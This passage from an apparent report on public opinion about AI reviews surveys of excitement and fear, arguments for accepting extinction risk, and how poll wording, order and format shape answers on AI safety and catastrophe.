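Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Melbourne researchers surveyed 48,340 people online, a method that can over-represent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies. In Nigeria, for example, respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated.

### Evidence from individual answers

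We need both answers from the same person to estimate the share of people who feel both fear and excitement more precisely than a minimum and a maximum. The largest source of this kind is Pew's question, in which 37% of Americans and a median of 42% across 25 countries said they felt both equally.

However, people who feel little of either may also answer "equally both." In the United States, 46% of adults told Pew that they were at least as excited as concerned, but only 33% told Ipsos that AI products excited them. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that at least 13% of Americans chose "equally both" without being excited. If the 9% who were more excited than concerned are all among Ipsos's 33%, at most 24% of Americans were both excited and equally concerned.

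Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans see AI's impact on society today as mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. Here too, "mixed" is an individual's answer, but it is a judgment about AI's effects rather than a feeling. An economist can conclude that AI has had mixed effects without feeling torn about it.

The most direct test of the affect heuristic for AI is the correlation between people's ratings of its risks and benefits. In Brauner's large German survey, this correlation was −0.64. In the small comparison of Germany and China by Brauner and colleagues, it was −0.50 among the Chinese participants and −0.34 among the Germans, though the German figure fell just short of statistical significance. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived risk accounts for between 12% and 41% of the variation in perceived benefit, depending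 on the sample. The correlations are negative, as the theory predicts, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

These correlations also allow a rough estimate of how many people are both excited and nervous. Suppose that half of all people are excited and half are nervous, as in the Ipsos averages, and that the strength of each feeling follows a bell curve. If the two feelings were as negatively correlated as judgments of risk and benefit are in these three samples, between 14% and 19% of people would feel both, compared with 25% if the feelings were unrelated. The actual correlation between the feelings may be weaker or stronger than the correlation between the judgments.

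Brauner and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two accounts. They think it entirely plausible for a person to see a development in AI as both highly beneficial and highly risky, but holding both views is uncomfortable, so people may simplify by bringing them into line. If so, people may start out ambivalent and form a more consistent opinion later, and mixed feelings will be more common in surveys among those who have not yet made up their minds.

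### Why some countries are more excited

Ipsos suggests that people are most excited about AI where they want their economic position to change. Its 2025 results fit that idea, because the countries where people were most excited, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where people most expected AI to help the economy. Gillespie and colleagues found that optimism was the dominant emotion in emerging economies, while worry was dominant in many advanced ones. They similarly suggest that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI.

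The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between countries. Within Thailand, the people who most want to change their position may be those who most fear losing their jobs, not those who are most excited.

Whether people want change is also a poor guide to whether they fear AI. India is one of the more excited countries, yet 63% of its people are nervous. According to Stanford HAI, nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by 2. If excitement and nervousness were opposite ends of one feeling, excitement should have fallen sharply.

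Ipsos also finds that many people use AI tools they don't always trust. In New Zealand, only 21% trusted AI's output enough not to double-check it. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

People who use AI despite misgivings about it aren't necessarily ambivalent. An employer may require them to use it, or they may use it for quick first drafts that they check anyway. In either case, their behaviour doesn't follow from one overall feeling about AI.

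### Mixed feelings within people, disagreement between them

Countries differ in how much of their mix of excitement and worry about AI comes from people who feel both, and how much from people who disagree. In India, about two-fifths of people or more feel both excited and nervous, which explains much of the mix there. In the United States, disagreement and one-sided worry account for most of it, because at most a third of adults feel both. Across the surveyed countries, the share of people with mixed feelings is probably between a sixth, the rough estimate from the correlations, and two-fifths, Pew's median for "equally both", which includes people whose feelings are mild.

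The remaining disagreement between people doesn't divide them into neat camps. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question about whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, but not by their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the variation was within them. Two people with similar views on religion, politics and authority may therefore disagree about AI.

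Some people who seem ambivalent about AI have different opinions about different uses of it. Someone who is excited about AI that reads medical scans and nervous about AI that selects military targets would agree with both of Ipsos' statements without being torn about either use. The Ipsos and Melbourne questions are also about AI as people now encounter it, in products and in society, so they can't show how many people are torn about transformative AI. Feelings about superintelligence seem much less mixed, at least in the United States, where little more than one in ten people in the CNN poll could be evenly torn or mainly excited about it.

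## Why would people welcome a technology they fear?

Many people who fear AI still want it because they hope for particular benefits, especially in medicine. Philosophers and psychologists also point to awe, the wish to escape death and the difficulty of imagining extinction, but the evidence for these explanations is thinner. Some people don't welcome AI but go along with it because they think nobody can stop it, or that another country will build it first.

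*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 Politico poll, about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. At least about 18% of adults therefore saw this risk but did not back a pause, though some of them may have been undecided.

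### Hopes that contain their own fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
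| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Control links the hopes and the fears. A general has dominance while his robot soldiers obey him and faces an uprising if they stop. In a lecture, Dihal argues that the fear comes with the hope because people want machines with humanlike qualities, which would also let the machines choose not to do what people want. For example, software that only follows a fixed procedure is unlikely to discover a new cancer drug. A system that can devise its own research plan might, but it could also devise a plan that its makers would hate.

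The mixture of fear and welcome is much older than computers. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC, who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. Cretans would have had reason to welcome him, and sailors to fear him.

Some polling suggests that people accept AI partly out of hope. In the Politico poll, 40% of Donald Trump's voters and 28% of Kamala Harris's said that developers should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about 66% of Americans agreed that AI in science and technology would let humanity "push beyond its current limits". About half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits. Four in ten thought AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. The objection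 to tampering with nature that Lennart Sjöberg found so important is therefore common but probably not the majority view.

Among Trump's voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and 40% wanted to continue for the benefits. Among Harris's voters, the figures were 70% and 28%. In both groups, these could be entirely different people, so the results don't show that hope outweighs fear in any one person.

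Cave and Dihal's pairs also describe hopes and fears in stories, which may work differently from those in people's minds. If each hope brought its own fear, people who hoped for more from AI would tend to fear it more. But in Brauner's German survey, people who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. A better test would measure each hope alongside its paired fear, for instance by asking the same people how much they long for a life without work and how much they dread becoming redundant.

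Even the hopes may be weaker than the stories suggest. The blog post *my hobby running deranged surveys* reports answers from a paid commercial online panel. Only 51% of Americans favoured a world in which everyone could work on whatever they liked, live well and leave the rest to robots, while 25% were opposed. The author suspected that the robots had put people off and asked again with magic instead, but support fell to 38%. Some respondents may have disliked the idea, and others may have refused to take it seriously.

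### Awe

Awe could explain attraction to AI even in people who expect no benefit from it. In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), the theologian Rudolf Otto described religious experience as an encounter with a mystery that terrifies and fascinates at once. Both reactions come from the same overwhelming power, so people can be fascinated while still terrified.

The historian David Nye applied a similar idea to technology in *American Technological Sublime* (1994), arguing that Americans came to feel about railways, great bridges, skyscrapers and rockets much as earlier writers had felt about mountains and waterfalls. In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt gave a more testable account. They proposed that people feel awe when they meet something vast that their existing ways of thinking can't take in, and that a sense of threat can colour the feeling. A machine that took an hour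 to solve a problem that had defeated experts for a century would seem to fit that description.

Direct evidence that awe makes people welcome AI is lacking. Elon Musk has said he would like to be alive to see how AI turns out, even if it turns out badly. That sounds like fascination, but one unusual man's remark is weak evidence about the public. In the closest experiment, Lee, Amores and colleagues' *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people received predictions about their own behaviour. Those who believed predictions from AI also tended to believe predictions from astrology and personality psychology. This suggests that some people trust AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, but it doesn't show that they are in awe of AI or that awe would make them accept danger.

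Immanuel Kant's view of the sublime also gives reason for doubt. He thought people can enjoy the sublimity of a storm or volcano only if they are safe from it. Spectators at a rocket launch stand miles away, but nobody could watch human extinction from a safe distance. Awe may therefore attract mainly people who don't quite believe the danger applies to them.

If vastness strongly attracted people, superintelligence should attract them more than ordinary AI does. Nearly nine in ten Americans in the CNN poll were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence. This counts against awe as a common reason for welcoming AI, but it isn't decisive, because people can feel awe without excitement. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of their participants an astonishing AI system, measuring awe in everyone, and then asking whether they would stop its development.

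### A bet against death

Everyone alive will die anyway, probably within a century, so someone who believes superintelligence could prevent ageing might accept a large risk of dying sooner in exchange for a chance of living much longer. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

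His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If building superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the expected years of life are:

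with superintelligence: (1 − *x*) × 1,400

without superintelligence: 40

The first number is larger as long as *x* is below about 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). At a 10% risk of extinction, people would expect 1,260 more years on average instead of 40.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at 33% for someone with 40 years left, 67% for an 80-year-old woman with 10 years left, and 25% for a student with 60 years left.

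Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and falls by a fifth each year. Under his formula, the best wait is then just over three years, when the risk is about 10%. At that point, another year of safety work would remove about 2 percentage points of risk, while roughly 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during that year.

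So a purely selfish person might well want a delay but not a ban, which is close to what most Americans tell pollsters. But most Americans want slower development now, whereas Bostrom summarises his tentative advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it fully. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

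If the argument is right, old, sick and poor people should be keenest on superintelligence, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. The evidence on age is mixed. In the Annenberg survey, older Americans were less pessimistic about AI than those under 30, but in most of the countries Pew surveyed, older adults leaned more towards concern than younger ones. One reason such predictions might fail, according to Bostrom, is that a grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandchild's sake.

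People do seem to want long, healthy lives. In the blogger's polling, 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, and 14% said they would not. According to National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 61% would stop their biological age at a particular year. However, 64% would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed no physical or mental decline, so they seem to value health more than length of life.

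But only 6% of respondents in the blogger's polling thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. This is strong evidence against the mortality argument as a description of public opinion, although respondents may not have connected superintelligence with longer life. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but has no survey to support this. Kruger's thought experiment would be a fairer test. In it, the world votes on a technology with a 90% chance of utopia, including cures for all diseases, and a 10% chance of extinction. Developers would build it only if a majority voted yes.

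*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive now, so Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing. A commenter on the online version objected that ordinary people want more than their own survival. For example, they want their children to live and the world to continue. The reply was that the paper examines one part of a fuller moral view.

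The calculation also leaves out people who refuse the bet. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Haggstrom refuses the bet in *Full speed ahead*. At 58 he probably has fewer years left than Bostrom's average person, and so more to gain from hurrying, but he calls arguments for accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

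The simple test also considers only the average. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would pass if the survivors got 1,400 years each, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom's fuller models give more cautious results because they account for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have.

The argument may describe a few developers better than it describes the public. In 2021, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than is rational for humanity as a whole.

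### Extinction at a distance

Some people may tolerate a risk of extinction because they can't picture it. In the first survey reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. Respondents also felt strongly that it needed to be prevented, averaging 6 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is greater than the difference between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but Parfit thought the second was greater because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its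 people, whereas extinction would destroy its whole future.

The experimenters randomly assigned 1,251 British participants and 855 Americans to one of five versions of the question. The table shows how many chose the second step, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
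| Catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants would have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future unless someone mentions it. In this respect, Bostrom's decision to count only existing people is close to how most people think without prompting. The last row is a problem for enthusiasts because the more wonderful the future they describe, the worse extinction may seem to the people they are trying to persuade.

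Neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation, because killing everyone alive would be terrible even if future generations didn't count. People might also be numb to such large numbers. Slovic calls it "psychic numbing" when concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on extinction. The median American in its first survey put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. The corresponding figures in China were 15% and 40%. In another of the paper's surveys, Americans ranked extinction sixth among eight social problems, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

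In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests that people had not fully grasped that humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city. But it didn't make them more inclined to put preventing extinction ahead of issues such as health care, and neither did 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences.

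This counts against a simple version of the distance explanation, in which people would change their priorities once they understood the numbers. They might also need to feel the danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and concluded that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and don't connect extinction to their own lives. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair, because people can care about AI and still put their rent and health insurance first.

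Extinction doesn't always seem remote to people. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that the best-supported reasons for not developing advanced AI concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The survey asked specifically about reasons to hold back, which prompted respondents to think about the danger. The apparent remoteness of extinction therefore better explains why fearful people do little about AI than why anyone welcomes it.

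### Giving up, and getting there first

People who believe AI is coming whatever they do may stop objecting to it. According to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, most Americans feel they have little or no power to decide whether AI plays a part in their lives. The Future of Life Institute found that most people expected superhuman AI to arrive whatever governments did. Resignation spares people the effort of resisting something they think they can't change, and to others it can look like acceptance.

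Rivalry with China can give people who fear AI a reason to want their own country to develop it faster, since they may think it would be even more dangerous in China's hands. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead in AI as to say that the United States was, though many were unsure. In the same survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to consider American leadership important (54% versus 34%). An earlier RAND report, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, similarly concluded that Americans care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China.

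When pollsters make people choose between safety and competition, though, a majority usually chooses safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Voters may become less willing to accept a slower pace if a Chinese company takes a clear lead.

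A pollster could separate welcome from resignation and rivalry by asking whether people would stop AI if every country stopped at the same time and nobody could cheat. People who welcome AI would say no, while people who are resigned to it or want it only because of China would say yes. Ordinary questions about the pace of AI development don't make this distinction, so some people who seem to tolerate AI may want it stopped but think that is impossible.

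### Trust in the people in charge

Most people can't inspect a nuclear reactor or an AI model, so they have to judge the people who run it. If they trust those people, they can see a technology as dangerous and still accept it, as passengers do when they board an aircraft. Trust also makes the other reasons for welcoming AI more persuasive. A possible cure matters little to people who don't expect companies to share it, and the risks of AI look much worse to people who suspect companies of lying about the odds.

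Americans mostly lack this trust in AI's makers and regulators. According to The Next Web (2026), Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. If people had to trust them to accept AI at all, far more would want it stopped. This distrust may explain why so many people who want AI's benefits also want outsiders to supervise the companies.

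Slovic argued in a 1993 article that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He asked students how imaginary news stories about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers, and bad news generally had a stronger effect than good news. He suggested that bad events are more noticeable because they are usually specific incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good management mostly consists of nothing happening. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible. And distrust sustains itself, since people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds.

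The polls on AI don't yet show a collapse of this kind. Trust in businesses' use of AI dipped in 2026, but Gallup notes that it was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt, though people can believe a company's warnings without trusting it to handle the danger.

One imaginary story in Slovic's study did raise trust considerably. In it, a board of local citizens and environmentalists monitored the plant and had the legal power to shut it down.

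## How firm are public opinions about AI catastrophe?

Most Americans want slower AI development and mandatory safety tests no matter how pollsters word the question, but support for a ban and estimates of the odds of extinction vary greatly with the wording.

People who use polls to question the legitimacy of AI development usually argue that most of the public wants AI to slow down, so companies that speed it up, and governments that let them, are defying the public. This argument is weaker if those opinions aren't firm. If people's answers change whenever a pollster rearranges the questions, it is unclear what they want. If they have heard little about the subject, their answers are a poor guide to what they would choose after learning more. If the issue hardly matters to them, politicians can safely ignore them. Weak opinions don't help the companies, though, because someone with only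 a vague objection to superintelligence hasn't agreed to it.

### Changing the alternatives

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, tested whether preferences about AI rules hold up when the question changes. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the two-day survey of 1,007 likely voters, which asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. Three questions asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, and the other five made them choose between two approaches.

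| Oversight option | Alternative | Chose oversight | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards set by government | Standards set by companies | 62% | 24% |

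Support for oversight was highest when the alternative was "no regulation", which meant that AI companies would face no rules and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. That option is easy to reject, so the 62% who preferred government standards to company ones are a better guide to how many people would back oversight in a real political fight.

The eight questions also described different policies, so they didn't test wording alone. A voter might want safety reviews without wanting the government to write the standards. Still, a majority backed oversight on all eight, even when the question mentioned red tape or slower innovation.

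Support for a ban was much less steady. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research proved that such systems would be safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Either 63% or 21% could therefore be truthfully quoted as the share of voters who chose a ban. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI, which seems right. Support for banning local data centres fell in the same way, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails.

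Voters gave their most lopsided answers when they were asked only to agree or disagree with a statement. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of voters both agreed with this and preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI. The two positions are compatible, since AI could become more powerful without becoming smarter than humans. The 82% is probably too high, though, because people tend to agree with a statement when they have no opinion or find it confusing, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024).

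### Changing the order

Earlier questions in a survey can suggest ideas that affect later answers, and YouGov faced this criticism in April 2023. It had asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. But it had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in AI development, and the pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

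YouGov therefore asked again later that month, in a poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question after the extinction question. It began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, listed eight other possible causes alongside AI, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Again 46% were concerned, 18% very and 28% somewhat.

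The poll changed several things at once, so some effects may have cancelled out. A cleaner test would have randomly split one sample between the two orders. Even so, the leading questions critics complained about probably did not produce the 46%.

The second poll also gives reasons not to read too much into "somewhat concerned". When YouGov asked early in the poll about the end of the human race from any cause, only 43% were concerned, fewer than were later concerned about AI. AI is one possible cause, so mentioning it must have prompted some of the concern. A quarter of Americans were also at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

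YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who were calling for a pause, and 60% when it added their critics' view. With about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. However, the second wording got 69% support in the larger poll a little earlier. That poll came soon after the technology leaders published their letter, so the news, or the position of the question, may have mattered more than the wording.

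### Who answers the questions

Both YouGov and the AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, and some panel members rush through surveys to collect a reward. In 2022 Pew Research Center asked people from such panels whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, although the share of Americans who hold such a license rounds to zero.

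False answers of this kind greatly inflate rare opinions, but they can't easily turn a minority into a majority of 65% to 22%. They are a bigger problem for estimating how many people fear an alien invasion than for showing that most voters want safety reviews. The institute's 4.2-point margin of error covers only chance, not careless answers or differences between people who join panels and people who don't. The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. It also reports that YouGov got similar results with the same questions in 2023, but YouGov's panel is opt-in too, so this is limited reassurance.

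Results for young people need the most caution. In the institute's opt-in poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which used a probability sample, found younger Americans more pessimistic than older ones. The questions differed, so the opt-in panel may not explain the conflict, but its result is too uncertain to support an argument about generations.

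The main findings don't depend on opt-in panels. Quinnipiac University found 86% support for independent safety standards, and the Associated Press reported that 64% of respondents told NORC that AI was developing too fast. Both polls used random samples.

### Concern without a prompt

Asking people whether AI could cause human extinction suggests the connection to them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, avoids this by asking people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI, but not someone who writes only "technology".

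The group recruits 300 American adults through Prolific. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. If each survey had 300 respondents, chance could explain the small rise between 2023 and 2024 but not the rise from 7% to 24%.

In April 2023, about 12% of one sample named AI unprompted, and 46% of another were concerned about it when YouGov asked. People who were sincerely concerned about AI could still have left it out of the open question, which allows only three answers. Someone who listed nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change might have put AI fourth. People can also name AI while thinking extinction almost impossible, so their answers reveal little about how likely they think it is. The group calls its method rough and says that some participants don't take the questions seriously. The upward trend is more informative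 than the 24%.

When people talk freely about AI, they mostly raise worries other than catastrophe. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions in March and April. The largest group, 33%, was concerned about AI but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were weak regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few people said that even the builders of AI didn't seem to be in control.

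Even people who expect an AI catastrophe rarely make AI a political priority. In Jain's poll of registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so were roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. About one in eighteen of the other voters ranked AI that highly, so voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

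Some of them may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician could prevent it. Others may have said "likely" to express unease rather than to make a forecast. Either way, a politician who ignored their fear of extinction would lose few votes at present. Jain expects this to change if the danger becomes visible, and compares AI to abortion, where opinion turned sharply against Republicans only after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

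### What arguments do to opinions

Critics of warnings about extinction often say these warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and faked images. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments at the University of Zurich with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

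In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

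The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the critics' view. But this result was only borderline significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

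A few alarming headlines can shift beliefs about catastrophe a little, but worrying more about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. Participants answered immediately after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or what years of such headlines would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also don't show where governments put their money and attention, and it treats distraction within institutions as an open question.

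The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people worry more about present problems than about catastrophe. Participants did rate present harms as more likely, but in the third experiment they thought that both would have about equally large impacts if they happened. People may be discounting catastrophe because it seems improbable, in which case better evidence of danger could change their priorities.

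*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey of March 2026, asked 89 respondents to estimate the risk by choosing one of seven ranges. After a talk and discussion, their average estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% chose the same range as before. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect seem much larger, but those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, so the median jumps 20 points if the person in the middle moves up one range.

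The result can't be generalised to the public, or even to Harvard. People chose to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the 180 who came completed both surveys. Before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same statement in 2024. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. His interviewer raised counterarguments, but the study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether opinions had reverted.

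The survey does provide a hint that opinions are less firm among people who are new to the subject. The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard little about it before, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, one possible way of making decisions about AI, try to avoid the problems of such an event by choosing members at random and inviting speakers from both sides.

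### Asking for a number

In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the answers to represent the population. The average was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures as what Americans think. The average is much higher than the other two because a minority gave very high numbers. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero.

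In June, half of adults put the chance of extinction from AI at about 15% or more. Two months earlier, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal options instead of asking for a number, an estimated 66% thought it "not at all likely". If opinions hadn't changed and both questions covered a similar period, at least 16% of adults would have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

The format in which people give their estimates matters even more. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of small probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer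 in the form "1-in-X". Their median estimate was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

Both the format and the examples changed, so it's unclear which mattered more. People who answer in percentages seldom go below 1%, while people who have just read about lightning may choose even longer odds. Neither median seems likely to be what these graduates really believed. Most of them had probably never formed a numerical estimate, and they produced one to suit the question.

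The Harvard survey had the same weakness. Only one of its seven ranges was below 5%, so a person who thought the risk was one in a thousand had to choose the lowest range. The Existential Risk Observatory also found that many people put a number on the risk from AI, sometimes a high one, even if they had not seen AI as an extinction risk.

Answers also depend on the time period in the question, as they should. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51% thought so within the next thousand years. A headline saying that half of Americans expect the end of humanity would be accurate but misleading without the time period.

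### The answers that recur

Most people say AI is moving too fast, however pollsters ask the question. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March through online panels, and 57% said "too fast" while 2% said "too slowly". NORC's figure was 64%, and an Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%. Results on people's general mood about AI vary much more between polls. Blue Rose found 44% optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic, whereas the Economist/YouGov poll found twice as many pessimists as optimists.

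Polls also repeatedly find majority support for compulsory safety tests, although its size varies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults wanted companies to disclose their safety-test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. When the AI Policy Institute included critics' arguments, 71% still backed mandatory tests before release, but only 59% backed government testing for national security risks. Support for halting development is not consistently a majority. It was 21% for a ban when safety standards were also an option, and 69% for a six-month pause just after the 2023 letter.

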